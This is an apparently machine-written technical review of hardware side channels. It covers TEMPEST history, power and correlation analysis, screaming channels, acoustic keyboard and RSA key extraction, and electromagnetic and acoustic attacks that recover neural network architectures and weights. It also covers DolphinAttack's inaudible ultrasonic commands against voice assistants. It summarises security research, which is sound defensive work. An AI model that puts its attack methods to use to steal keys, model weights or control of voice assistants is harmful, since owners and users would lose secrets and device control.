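# Electromagnetic and acoustic leakage from AI hardware, and inaudible voice commands against speech systems

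## What hardware gives off and what microphones take in

Every working computer unintentionally gives off radio waves, magnetic fields and sound. These emanations change with the work the machine is doing, so a person who records them can learn about that work without logging in. Security engineers call this a side channel, meaning a physical or timing by-product of a computation that reveals something about it. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Emission Security* defines it as a channel that nobody engineered for communication, which also covers the current a chip draws and the heat it sheds. For decades the people who worried about such leaks were protecting cipher machines and, later, smart cards. Since about 2018 researchers have applied the same methods to chips that run neural networks.

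Attackers can also send signals into a device. A microphone turns air pressure into voltage, and a voice assistant acts on whatever words its software finds in that voltage. An attacker can therefore use ultrasound, which people cannot hear, to make a phone or smart speaker carry out a command. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) describe such attacks as the dual of side-channel leakage, because the attacker changes values inside a device instead of inferring them. They also explain that encryption does not help, because it protects digital messages between chips, while the microphone turns sound into voltage before any digital message exists, and nothing in an analogue voltage proves where it came from.

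### Why a chip radiates

Almost all computer chips consist of CMOS transistors, tiny switches that ideally draw current only when they change state. A clock signal, which alternates between high and low at a steady rate, sets when they may switch. The changing current produces a changing magnetic field, part of which travels away as a radio wave. The same changes in current make some components on the circuit board vibrate, which produces sound. The number of transistors that switch in a given clock cycle depends on the instruction and the data, so the field depends on them too. In *The EM Side–Channel(s)* (2002), Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues pointed out that radio emanations carry more information than a power measurement, because each component that carries current adds its own emanation, whereas a power meter gives one total for the whole chip.

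Some of these emanations come straight from the bursts of current, and they are weak and hard to separate from noise. Others ride on a stronger signal. Circuits packed closely together affect one another slightly, so a clock signal can grow a little stronger or weaker with the data moving beside it. Radio engineers know the pattern as amplitude modulation, and they write it as

s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

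Here f is the frequency of the steady wave, called the carrier, φ is its phase (where in its cycle it starts), and A(t) is its strength over time. An AM radio station varies A(t) on purpose to carry speech or music, while a chip varies it by accident, leaving a record of the computation in A(t). *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, with f set to the card's clock frequency of 2,565 MHz. A receiver tuned to f can discard the cosine and keep only A(t), so an eavesdropper does not have to sample the signal billions of times a second.

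An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues shows how much the carrier helps. They programmed a smart card to repeat a loop of 13 clock cycles, which at 3.68 MHz is about 283,000 repetitions a second. In the direct signal, the loop was not visible over time, and it appeared in the frequency spectrum only after they magnified the faint parts of the plot. When they kept the probe in the same place and tuned an AM receiver to the 41st multiple of the clock frequency, the loop stood out clearly.

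Modulation also adds new frequencies to the signal. If A(t) rises and falls at a steady rate g, multiplying it by the carrier produces the carrier at f and two fainter copies, called sidebands, at f − g and f + g. *FASE* (Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic, 2015) presents a method for finding modulated signals by their sidebands. Its test programs alternated between heavy and light memory use about 43,300 times a second, which produced sidebands near 0.98 and 1.07 MHz around a carrier near 1.02 MHz. Repeating the run at slightly different rates helped distinguish these sidebands from radio stations, because only the sidebands move with the rate. In the computers tested, the strongest signals of this kind came from voltage regulators, the periodic refreshing of memory, and the memory clock. The regulators' signal follows the power that a component draws, so an eavesdropper can roughly track that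 power from a distance. The processor's clock gave only a weak signal, which did not vary measurably with the processor's activity.

To meet limits on radio interference, manufacturers vary the clock frequency slightly, which spreads the signal's energy over a band and lowers the peak. This does not prevent leakage, because the modulation survives the spreading. Callan and colleagues still found the memory clock, and Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, still picked up signals from GPUs several metres away.

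The attack on microphones uses the same formula, but here the attacker chooses A(t). In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) transmitted the sound (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft), where m(t) is a spoken command and f is above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. A(t) is therefore 1 + m(t).

### Near field and far field

An electromagnetic emanation weakens at different rates near its source and far from it. In the near field, close to the source, the strongest components of the field weaken with the square or cube of the distance. In the far field, the signal is a travelling wave whose strength falls only in inverse proportion to distance. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the power of a far-field signal to a quarter, and that of the steepest near-field component to one sixty-fourth. A probe held millimetres from a chip gets a strong signal and can isolate one part of the silicon,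 while an antenna across the room receives only the radiated wave, mixed with other radio signals.

A common formula puts the boundary at

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the largest dimension of whatever is radiating and λ is the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues apply it to the RTX 4090. At 2,565 MHz the wavelength is about 12 cm, and they take the GPU's die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor, as 2.5 cm across. That gives R = 2 × (0.025 m)² / 0.12 m, or about 1 cm, which would place nearly any antenna in the far field.

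They note that the die may not be the part that radiates. Because D is squared in the formula, a 30 cm stretch of radiating circuit board would move the boundary out to 1.5 m, putting both of their antenna distances, 25 cm and 100 cm, in the near field. Engineers also normally reserve the formula for sources longer than about half a wavelength, and a 2.5 cm die is shorter than that. For small sources, they set the boundary in wavelengths instead. Agrawal and colleagues put the near field at no more than one wavelength, which is 12 cm here, and a stricter convention starts the far field at two wavelengths. The 1 cm figure is therefore probably too low, and the distance in centimetres is a safer basis for comparing experiments than the label "far field".

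### What a network can give away

A neural network is a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The network learns its weights in training. Its architecture is the list of its layers, with their types, order and sizes. Here, a hyperparameter is a setting of one layer, such as the size of a filter in an image network or the number of attention heads in a language model. The word can also refer to training settings such as the learning rate.

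Although many companies build on published designs, Xiao and colleagues argue that a model's architecture is valuable to an attacker, mainly because it helps with later attacks. An attacker who can only send queries to a hidden model usually trains a substitute and develops attacks on that, and the attacks transfer better when the substitute has the same architecture. Their examples are stickers that make a car misread a road sign, and an insider who works out whether a particular patient's record was in a medical model's training data. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) also states that an adversary must know the number and types of a model's layers before extracting its weights.

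A neural network's architecture leaks fairly readily because different types of layers do different work for different lengths of time. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. In the recordings, convolution layers (which slide small filters over an image) appear as repeated peaks, and the common activation function ReLU appears as sharp spikes. Counting the repetitions gives the number of layers in a simple model, and the duration of each layer narrows down its hyperparameters. These patterns are harder to distinguish on hardware that runs many operations in parallel.

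Weights are worth more than the architecture and are much harder to get. Training a large network can cost tens of millions of dollars, as Horvath and colleagues note, and anyone with both the architecture and the weights has the finished product. A single weight changes the signal only slightly, so attackers collect many traces (recordings of the leaked signal while the device computes) and use correlation analysis, which tests which guess for a secret number best predicts the measurements. Attackers recover weights one after another, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* stresses that a mistake in one can spoil the recovery of those that follow. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Only those weights are then secret, so the attacker has fewer to recover.

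The inputs are a different kind of secret because they may belong to the user rather than the model's owner. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) aims to recover confidential data from a single measurement taken while a publicly known network processes it. Signals also differ in what they reveal. Earlier work summarised in *Guess My Weight* (2026) used timing to identify activation functions, and power and electromagnetic measurements to learn about inputs and layer types.

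### Inside a GPU

Large neural networks run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. On a consumer graphics card, the GPU die sits among separate memory chips (DRAM) with their own clock. Nvidia divides the die into blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each of which can run hundreds of threads, or small streams of instructions. A multiprocessor handles threads in groups of 32 called warps, whose threads start together and, in efficient programs, stay in step. The arithmetic happens in general-purpose CUDA cores or in Tensor Cores, specialised units that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction and that language models rely on heavily. Results go into registers, tiny stores beside the arithmetic units, and overwriting a register flips bits, which draws current.

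Memory and cores leak different information. Each layer of a neural network reads and writes memory in its own pattern, so memory traffic rises and falls as the network moves from layer to layer. Xiao and colleagues compared a log of memory traffic with the radio signal from the same GPU and found that the two stepped up and down together. The memory signal therefore suits an attacker who wants the network's architecture. Horvath and colleagues measured much stronger radiation at the memory frequency than at the core clock, but they tuned to the core clock because they wanted the weights and expected the weaker signal to be more closely tied to the data. Other attackers who want weights may have to do the same.

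### From microphone to command

The voice assistants that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2017, including Siri and Alexa, captured sound through the same basic chain of parts. Most of the devices used a MEMS microphone, in which sound bends a thin membrane facing a fixed plate and produces a small electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above 20 kHz, and a converter samples the rest, typically 44,100 times a second, which limits the digital recording to frequencies below about 22 kHz.

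This chain can respond to ultrasound, which it should in theory ignore, because the membrane and amplifier come before the filter. Their distortion, known as microphone nonlinearity, can turn ultrasound into a signal in the audible band, which the filter lets through.

Software then processes the signal in two phases, activation and recognition. During activation, the device waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". In 2017 an Amazon Echo accepted its wake word from anyone, while Siri required the voice of the person who had trained it. Recognition turns the speech that follows into text, usually on a remote server and usually for any speaker. Any voice check covered only the wake word. A command such as dialling a number or opening a web page then ran with whatever permissions the assistant had.

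### Four questions for every attack

Research teams choose their own targets and assumptions, so similar-sounding results may describe very different threats. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) compares attacks by factors that include what the attacker knows and how much the attacker controls the inputs.

Attacks differ in the access they need. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* observes that weight-extraction attacks have generally assumed unrestricted physical access to the device, and some researchers removed the heatsink to get a probe onto the chip. Xiao and colleagues did not touch the victim's hardware or software. Many attacks on weights also require choosing the inputs, which an outsider may not be able to do.

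Reported attacks work at distances from millimetres to several metres, and an obstacle such as a wall or a pane of glass weakens the signal further.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know beforehand. Horvath and colleagues found weight-related leakage from a language model at 100 cm through glass, but they assumed that they already knew seven weights and searched only for the eighth, among 5,106 candidates, using 2 million traces. Xiao and colleagues assumed no knowledge of the victim's network, although their method worked best when they knew the GPU model. Knowledge of the device is often easy to get, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker would buy the same phone and study it.

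Leakage attacks differ in what they recover and how much of it. An attack may recover only one of a model's weights, or the correct number of layers but not their settings. Voice attacks differ in what they can make a device do. Across the 16 device models that Zhang and colleagues tested, this ranged from playing music on an Amazon Echo to starting a FaceTime call, which would let the attacker see and hear the room.

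## Electromagnetic leakage from cipher machines to radio chips, 1943–2018

The study of radio leaks from cipher machines began with an accident at Bell Labs in 1943.

### A cipher machine that radiated its messages

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages by combining each character with one from a secret tape, which they used only once. They did this with the 131-B2 mixer, a device sold to them by Bell Telephone. While testing one of these mixers, a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. On closer examination, the researcher could read the unencrypted message from the spikes. The story comes from *TEMPEST*, an internal history that the US National Security Agency released in part in 2007. *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009) names its author as Jeffrey Friedman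 and dates it to 1972.

In theory nobody can break this kind of encryption if the tape is random, because any message of the same length could have produced the same encrypted text. The radiation could still reveal the message because it came from equipment that also handled the unencrypted text. Crypto Museum, a website about the history of cipher machines, traces the radiation to the teleprinter's relays (electrically driven switches). Five relays represented each character, and they did not all operate at the same moment, so an eavesdropper could work out the character from the separate signals.

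The Signal Corps, which ran the Army's communications, doubted that anyone could exploit the leakage outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers therefore set up their equipment in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 m) from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plain text.

### TEMPEST and its remedies

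Within about six months Bell had found three ways for the signal to escape: as radio waves, as currents on power and signal lines, and as magnetic fields. It proposed three remedies. Shielding encloses the equipment in metal, and filtering blocks unwanted signals on the cables. Masking signals are extra emissions that bury the revealing ones. (Cryptographers later gave the name "masking" to a different technique, which splits a secret value into random shares.)

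Bell built a mixer with shielding and filtering, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat and made maintenance difficult, and the Army would have had to send every machine back to be modified. Instead, the Signal Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. After the war most of the people involved went home, and the problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same type of mixer about a quarter of a mile down its signal line. Engineers then installed filters, which worked fairly well on the lines but did not stop the radio waves. The NSA's predecessor ordered its stations to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once, or get a waiver. Friedman writes that the 200 feet was arbitrary, chosen as the largest distance that officials thought most stations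 could control.

TEMPEST was the NSA's cover name for the whole problem. Investigators examined the other cipher machines and found that all of them radiated. According to the NSA history, signals could travel half a mile or more through the air, and a mile or more along conductors such as telephone lines and water pipes. The machines also leaked information through sound.

Some leaks discovered in the 1950s closely resemble those used in modern attacks. Engineers modified teleprinters so that all the relays operated together, producing one spike per character instead of five. The size of that spike still varied with the character, and analysts could still read it quickly. A ten-wire system was meant to make every character radiate identically, but nobody could keep it balanced in practice. In rotor machines, the voltage on the power line fluctuated with the number of rotors moving. Smart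 cards later leaked their keys in much the same way, because their power consumption depends on how many parts switch at once.

Using less power also reduced leakage. In 1956 the Naval Research Laboratory developed a mixer that ran on much lower voltages and currents and radiated far less. But many users needed stronger signals to drive distant teleprinters, so the new machines had an option to raise the signal level again.

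The declassified evidence that other countries exploited these leaks is circumstantial. In 1962 an American officer in Japan inspecting the area around his cipher centre found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet away. It was gone by the next day. Friedman also points out that Soviet interference rules from 1954 were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters produced much less interference. Certification under TEMPEST standards continues today, and many of the limits remain secret.

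### Computer screens on a television set

In 1985 Wim van Eck, who worked in the laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that a television set was enough to read data from radiation. Engineers outside the military had believed this took professionals with very sophisticated equipment.

Computer screens then used cathode-ray tubes, in which a beam of electrons draws the picture line by line. The display amplifies the video signal that controls the beam from a few volts to several hundred, so this signal usually dominates the broadband radiation. Because the signal switches sharply on and off, it also contains energy at many multiples of its basic frequency, called harmonics. Each harmonic closely resembles a television broadcast, so a television can display it. The received signal lacks only the timing pulses that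 mark the start of each line and picture, so the image drifts across the screen. Van Eck supplied the pulses with an add-on that cost about $15.

With a simple antenna, Van Eck got a clear picture at about 50 m, or about 10 m when the display had a metal case. He estimated that a normal television could reach about 1 km and 200 m respectively, but these larger figures deserve some caution. Going from 50 m to 1 km takes about 26 decibels of extra signal. Van Eck counted on 10 from a better antenna and up to 3 from nearby reflecting objects, which would extend the range to only about 220 m. The rest depended on his finding that displays radiated most strongly at frequencies between the television bands, where he had not tested reception.

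All the displays met the proposed limits on radio interference. Those limits protect other people's reception, and a signal too weak to disturb a neighbour's programme can still carry readable text. The Dutch radio authorities had received several complaints from people whose sets accidentally picked up information from a nearby travel agency.

In February 1985, van Eck's team tested the method in London with the BBC, using a van with a 10 m mast, and found that they could read screens inside buildings from a large distance. Many people watched them, but nobody asked what they were doing. According to *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, van Eck's paper and a five-minute BBC demonstration brought the problem to public attention. Before that, information on preventing such eavesdropping was not freely available, as van Eck complained, and the American and NATO test standards were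 classified.

Van Eck also assessed whether the military's remedies would suit ordinary offices. Shielding was difficult because a display needs a transparent front, cables and air vents, and reducing the radiation could double or triple its price. Running other terminals in the same room did not mask the signal either, because each terminal radiated most strongly at its own frequencies, even when two were of the same type, and an eavesdropper could tune to one of them. This casts some doubt on the old instruction to run ten teleprinters at once, although teleprinters are different machines. Van Eck's own proposal, on which he had patents pending, was to draw the lines of the screen in a secret and changing order, for about $20 per terminal. He considered this adequate for most homes and offices, but not full protection.

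It is hard to say how much of this eavesdropping went on. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* notes that there are few published cases in which an attacker gained anything practical from it. One often-quoted case is from the First World War, when soldiers listened in on enemy field telephones that used the ground as their return wire.

### From reading signals to testing guesses

Bell's engineers and van Eck could read their signals more or less directly. On a modern cipher chip, noise usually hides the signal from a single secret bit, so from 1996 cryptographers tested guesses about the secret against many measurements.

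*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed how to recover a private key using only the time a device takes to perform operations with it. A simple program for these ciphers works through the key one bit at a time and performs an extra multiplication when the bit is 1. The time for that multiplication varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied, and an attacker who knows the input can predict it. If the attacker guesses a bit correctly, the predictions match the measured times over many messages, and the attacker moves on to the next bit. Kocher wrote that the attack takes little computation and often requires only known ciphertext, meaning encrypted messages that an eavesdropper could collect.

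In 1999 Kocher, Jaffe and Jun applied similar reasoning to the power consumption of a smart card running DES, then a standard cipher, and called the method differential power analysis. The attacker records a trace of the card's power draw during each of many encryptions, then guesses a small part of the key and uses the guess to predict one bit inside the cipher for each encryption. The attacker sorts the traces into two piles according to the predicted bit and subtracts one pile's average from the other's. If the guess is right, the difference shows a peak at the moment when the card handles that bit, whereas a wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random and the averages nearly cancel.

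This works because the attacker can test the key in small pieces. AES, the cipher that replaced DES, can use a 128-bit key, which has far too many possible values to try one by one. But its first round combines each byte of the key with one byte of the input and looks up the result in a table, so an attacker can test the 256 possible values of each byte separately. Testing all 16 bytes this way takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

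Measuring a device's power use usually requires connecting equipment to its supply. In 2001 Quisquater and Samyde showed that an attacker could use a smart card's electromagnetic field instead. *BlueScream* (Ayoub, Cayre and colleagues, 2024) describes the threat as similar in impact to power measurement. In 2002 Agrawal and colleagues, whose smart-card experiment appears in the previous section, published their own electromagnetic attacks. They also observed leakage from a 2,048-bit cipher operation at up to 12 m.

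### Correlation analysis by hand

Basic differential power analysis predicts one bit at a time. Correlation analysis, which Brier, Clavier and Olivier published in 2004, uses a formula called a leakage model to predict the strength of the signal from a whole data value.

The usual leakage models start from the bursts of current that transistors draw when they switch. Camurati, Poeplau and colleagues (2018), in *Screaming Channels*, explain that changes from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 both draw current, though the first draws more. Power consumption should therefore depend on how many bits change between the old value and the new one, the Hamming distance. If the old value is always zero, this equals the number of 1 bits in the new value, the Hamming weight.

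Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret number, as a neural network does with its weights. The secret is 5, and the attacker measures the signal once for each of the inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. For each guess at the secret, the attacker multiplies the guess by each input and counts the 1 bits in the result. With guess 5 and input 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the prediction is 4.

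| Input | Reading | Guess 3 | Guess 5 | Guess 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.00 | 0.99 | −0.40 |

The last row is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions and readings rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated:

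r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √( Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)² )

Here p is a prediction, m is a reading, and the bar marks an average. The readings average 3.0, and they differ from that average by −0.9, −1.1, 1.2, 0 and 0.8. The predictions for guess 5 also average 3, and they differ by −1, −1, 1, 0 and 1. The products of the paired differences add up to 4.0. The squared differences add up to 4.1 for the readings and 4 for the predictions, so r = 4.0 / √(4.1 × 4) ≈ 0.99. The attacker does not need to know how many volts one bit corresponds to, because changing the scale of the readings does not change r.

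Guess 10 gives the same predictions as guess 5, because doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end and leaves the number of 1 bits unchanged. Guesses 20 and 40 tie with them for the same reason. Attackers break such ties by measuring a later step, when the chip adds the product to something else. Suppose the chip adds the product to a running total, which the attacker knows to be 1. If the secret is 5, the chip now handles 6, 11, 16, 26 and 31, which contain 2, 3, 1, 3 and 5 one bits. For guess 10, the totals would be 11, 21, 31, 51 and 61, with 3, 3, 5, 4 and 5 one bits. The correlation between the two lists of bit counts is only about 0.17, so a second set of readings, taken during the addition, separates the guesses.

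Five readings are also too few for a reliable answer. In this example, guess 21 is wrong but still reaches a correlation of 0.98. Real attacks use thousands or millions of traces to overcome noise and to keep wrong guesses from fitting by chance.

### A test for leakage

Correlation analysis requires a guess about what the chip is computing and a model of how it leaks. A manufacturer who only wants to know whether a chip leaks can do without both, using a test that Goodwill and colleagues proposed in 2011. The evaluator records one set of traces while the device processes the same data every time, and another while it processes random data. Welch's t-test then compares the two sets at each point in time. Camurati, Francillon and Standaert (2020), in *Understanding Screaming Channels*, give the formula as

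t = (X̄ − Ȳ) / √( var(X)/Nx + var(Y)/Ny )

where X̄ and Ȳ are the average signals in the two sets, var is the variance (how widely the readings scatter), and Nx and Ny are the numbers of traces. Evaluators usually take a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of a leak.

A device that passes the test with a few traces may fail with more. Suppose the averages are 10.2 and 10.0 and both variances are 4. With 100 traces in each set, t is about 0.7, which looks like noise. With 10,000 in each set, the same difference gives t of about 7.1. Failing the test shows that the signal depends on the data, but not that anyone could recover a key from it.

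### Chips that broadcast their own leakage

For small devices, these attacks still needed a probe within millimetres of the chip. In 2018 Camurati and colleagues found an exception in mixed-signal chips, such as common Bluetooth and WiFi chips, which put a processor and a radio on the same piece of silicon to save money and space. The processor's switching creates electrical noise, which spreads through the silicon into the radio transmitter. There it changes the strength of the radio's carrier, and the transmitter amplifies the result and sends it out through the antenna. The researchers called these leaks "screaming channels".

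The leak appears at predictable frequencies. If the radio transmits at 2,400 MHz and the processor's clock runs at 64 MHz, copies appear at 2,336 and 2,464 MHz, among others. The radio can be sending anything, as long as it transmits while the processor encrypts. The idea may be older, since the 2020 paper notes that an NSA document from 1982 mentions intended communication signals as possible carriers for leaks, with the details blacked out.

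The team attacked AES software on a common Bluetooth chip, using a template, or reference recording, made beforehand. They recovered the full key from 10 m away in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio waves. Their list of successful attacks gives 1,428 traces for this distance, although the running text gives 428. Each trace is the average of 500 measurements. In an ordinary office, background noise raised the number of traces needed to 52,589 at only 1 m, about 37 times as many as at 10 m in the chamber.

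In a more realistic follow-up attack in 2020, Camurati and colleagues built the template over a cable, then attacked a different chip of the same model five months later, from 15 m away in an office. Recovering the key took 5,000 traces, each averaged over 1,000 measurements, and a search through up to 2²³ (about 8 million) likely keys. The template still worked because the leak kept the same shape at different distances, up to the 10 m they studied. Earlier work on ordinary electromagnetic leakage had found that the Hamming model starts to fit poorly beyond about 5 cm. They could also pick out individual encryptions at 60 m, but did not recover a key at that range. The chip's dedicated AES circuit was harder to attack than AES software, and they did not recover its key.

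Because the leak appears at many frequencies, an attacker can record several of them at once. Guillaume, Pelcat and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Multi-Screaming-Channel Attacks* that each frequency carries the same information with different noise, so combining them should make the signal clearer. Doing so halved the number of traces needed and allowed an attack at 30 m, which the researchers believe is the longest distance reported. Such attacks often leave a ranked list of possible keys for the attacker to try. An ordinary computer took about five minutes to try 2³² keys and about a day to try 2³⁹.

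Most of these experiments used custom software that encrypted constantly while the radio was on. A normal Bluetooth device uses its long-term key only briefly, when it sets up a connection, and may not be transmitting at that moment. Ayoub and colleagues overcame this by posing as a device that the victim had already paired with and making the victim transmit for longer. They recovered the full key after modifying the victim's firmware and reducing the radio noise around it. With the standard firmware they recovered only part of the key, and concluded that noise remains a problem for an attacker in real conditions.

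An attacker may be able to induce leakage instead of waiting for the victim's own radio to transmit. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes doing this by sending electromagnetic signals into a device and exploiting the nonlinearity of its hardware. Its case studies include audio recordings obtained this way.

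## Sound as a leak, from cipher machines to AI processors

Spies listened to the sounds of cipher machines as well as to their radio waves. In 1956 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used a telephone tap to eavesdrop on a Hagelin cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy and recovered its secret key from the sound. The former MI5 officer Peter Wright described the operation, codenamed ENGULF, in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987). The CIA also recorded the sounds of cipher machines printing unencrypted text.

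By 1982 the NSA officially listed sound as a way equipment could leak secrets. Civilian standards have covered it less. *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023) points out that a draft of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment, did not count sound as a side channel.

### Printers and keyboards

Printers and keyboards leak text quite directly, because different characters make different sounds. A dot-matrix printer, for example, forms each letter by driving pins against an inked ribbon. Michael Backes and colleagues trained software to recognise printed text from this noise. The software was 72% accurate, rising to 95% when they added a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that corrects unlikely sequences of words.

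In 2004 Dmitri Asonov and Rakesh Agrawal of IBM trained a small neural network to identify keys by their sound. It worked on computer keyboards, a telephone, a cash machine's keypad and two keys of a laptop. A year later researchers at Berkeley developed an attack that did not need a recording of the victim typing a known text. It used two hidden Markov models, one to turn groups of similar sounds into likely letters and another to correct the spelling and grammar. The second could change "Hwllo" to "Hello", for instance.

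Later attacks used devices people already have around them instead of a hidden microphone. In their review of this work, Harrison and colleagues describe one attack that identified 74.3% of keystrokes over an internet call. Another, over Skype, placed the right key among its five best guesses 91.7% of the time if the attacker knew the victim's typing style.

Harrison and colleagues then used deep learning. They pressed each of 36 keys on one laptop 25 times in a row, converted each sound into an image of its frequencies over time, and trained an image-recognition network on the images. The network identified 95% of the keystrokes recorded by a nearby phone and 93% of those recorded through Zoom, compared with about 3% for random guessing. However, the experiment did not test ordinary typing. Zoom's noise suppression also made the loudness vary so much that the software adjusted its detection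 threshold until it found the right number of keystrokes, which a real eavesdropper would not know.

These systems do much worse on keyboards that were not in their training data. For the master's thesis *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, Maurya (2026) recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards. Strong acoustic models lost about 40 percentage points on unfamiliar keyboards, because they had largely learned the sound of a particular machine's switches, case and position relative to the microphone. Maurya trained a model to ignore these features, which cut the loss to under 18 points, and then used a language model to correct the remaining errors.

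Language models help most with ordinary sentences and little with random passwords. If errors are independent, an attacker who identifies 95% of keys gets all 12 characters of a password right 54% of the time (0.95¹²). An earlier phone-based attack identified 91% of keys in its own tests but only 72% when both the typist and the keyboard were unfamiliar. At 72%, the chance of getting all 12 characters right falls to about 2%.

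### RSA keys from the whine of a laptop

Sound can also reveal secrets that nobody types, such as encryption keys. In December 2013, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) used it to extract full 4,096-bit RSA keys from several models of laptop, each within an hour. A sensitive microphone with a parabolic dish worked from 4 m, and an ordinary mobile phone worked from 30 cm. When Shamir and Tromer presented their first results in 2004, their microphone had to be within 20 cm of an open computer.

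The sound comes from vibrating capacitors and coils in the voltage regulator, not from the fan or hard disk. The regulator keeps the supply voltage steady as the processor's power use changes. People sometimes hear the sound as a faint, high-pitched whine called coil whine.

A microphone cannot pick out a processor's individual operations, which happen billions of times a second, but it can record the steady tone produced when a long calculation repeats similar operations for many milliseconds. *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* gives the upper frequency limit as under 20 kHz for common microphones and a few hundred kilohertz for ultrasonic ones. A better microphone would not help much beyond that, because air soon turns faster vibrations into heat.

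An RSA private key depends on two large secret primes, p and q. GnuPG, a free encryption program, decrypted a message by raising it to a large power, first modulo p and then modulo q, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. In the recordings, the tone changes halfway through each decryption, when the program switches primes. Different keys also produce different tones, so an eavesdropper could tell which of several keys a computer was using.

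To read a key, the attacker had to choose the messages. The attack finds a secret prime one bit at a time, using for each bit an encrypted message whose sound during decryption depends on that bit. As a toy example, suppose the prime has five bits and the attacker already knows that it begins with 10. To find the third bit, the attacker submits 19, which is 10011 in binary. If the third bit is 1, the prime is at least 20, so dividing 19 by it leaves a remainder of 19. If the third bit is 0, the prime is at most 19 and the remainder is small (2 if the prime is 17).

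In a real attack the submitted number ends in a long run of 1s. If the number is smaller than the prime, division leaves this pattern intact, and if it is larger, the remainder looks random. GnuPG then multiplied by the result about 2,000 times during one exponentiation, and its multiplication code behaved differently for regular and irregular numbers. This tiny difference recurred at every step, so it lasted long enough to change the tone. In one demonstration the strongest tone was at 35.2 kHz when the bit was 0 and at 38.1 kHz when it was 1. Both are too high for a typical phone to pick up, so the phone version relied on laptops that gave off lower tones.

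An attacker also needs the victim's computer to decrypt these messages. Genkin and colleagues used e-mail, because Enigmail, a popular add-on for the Thunderbird mail program, automatically decrypted incoming messages to notify the user. Ordinary background noise gave little protection, since fan and room noise is loudest below 10 kHz and the useful signals were mostly above that. Metal shielding can also fail, because the metal honeycomb over an enclosure's air vents blocks radio waves but lets sound through. In one test the team recorded the signal through a double layer of the honeycomb, though a sheet of cardboard blocked it.

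The team reported the flaw to GnuPG's developers before publishing and helped them test a fix, which the developers released on the same day as the paper. The fix made the broad pattern of the calculation independent of the attacker's input. Genkin and colleagues prefer this approach to quieter hardware because an attacker can often amplify whatever leakage remains, as the team had done. A related technique, ciphertext blinding, multiplies each message by a random number before decryption and removes its effect afterwards, so the attacker no longer controls the number that the program works on. The fix stopped key extraction, but an eavesdropper could still tell one RSA key from another.

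### What microphones have picked up from GPUs

GPUs also have voltage regulators, which often whine. PC Perspective's *A Potentially More Harmful Coil Whine Issue* (2016) notes that graphics cards whine at very high frame rates. This is probably because drawing each frame takes a burst of power, so 1,000 frames a second produce 1,000 bursts a second, a frequency well within human hearing.

Very little has been published on the sound of GPUs running neural networks. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?*, by Maia, Xiao and colleagues, measures magnetic fields, despite its title. In the main acoustic experiment, *Music to My Ears* (2024), Arefin and Serwadda recorded a Jetson Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots and similar devices, and a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 2060 Super graphics card while they ran well-known image-recognition networks. They assumed the attacker was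 a customer who had the device on the premises but could not open the software. For the desktop, they removed the side panel, placed a microphone with a parabolic reflector 10 cm away, and fixed the graphics card's fan at 60% so its speed would not affect the results.

They trained classifiers on 70 recordings of each network and tested them on 30 more, made on a different day. The table shows the best result for each task across four classifiers and four sets of input images.

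| Task | Device | Options | Random guess | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a known network | RTX 2060 Super | 10 | 10% | 85.5% |
| | Jetson Nano | 7 | 14% | 96.4% |
| Identify the family of an unfamiliar variant | RTX 2060 Super | 9 | 11% | 42.1% |
| | Jetson Nano | 7 | 14% | 37.0% |
| Identify a known variant | RTX 2060 Super | 23 | 4% | 68.8% |
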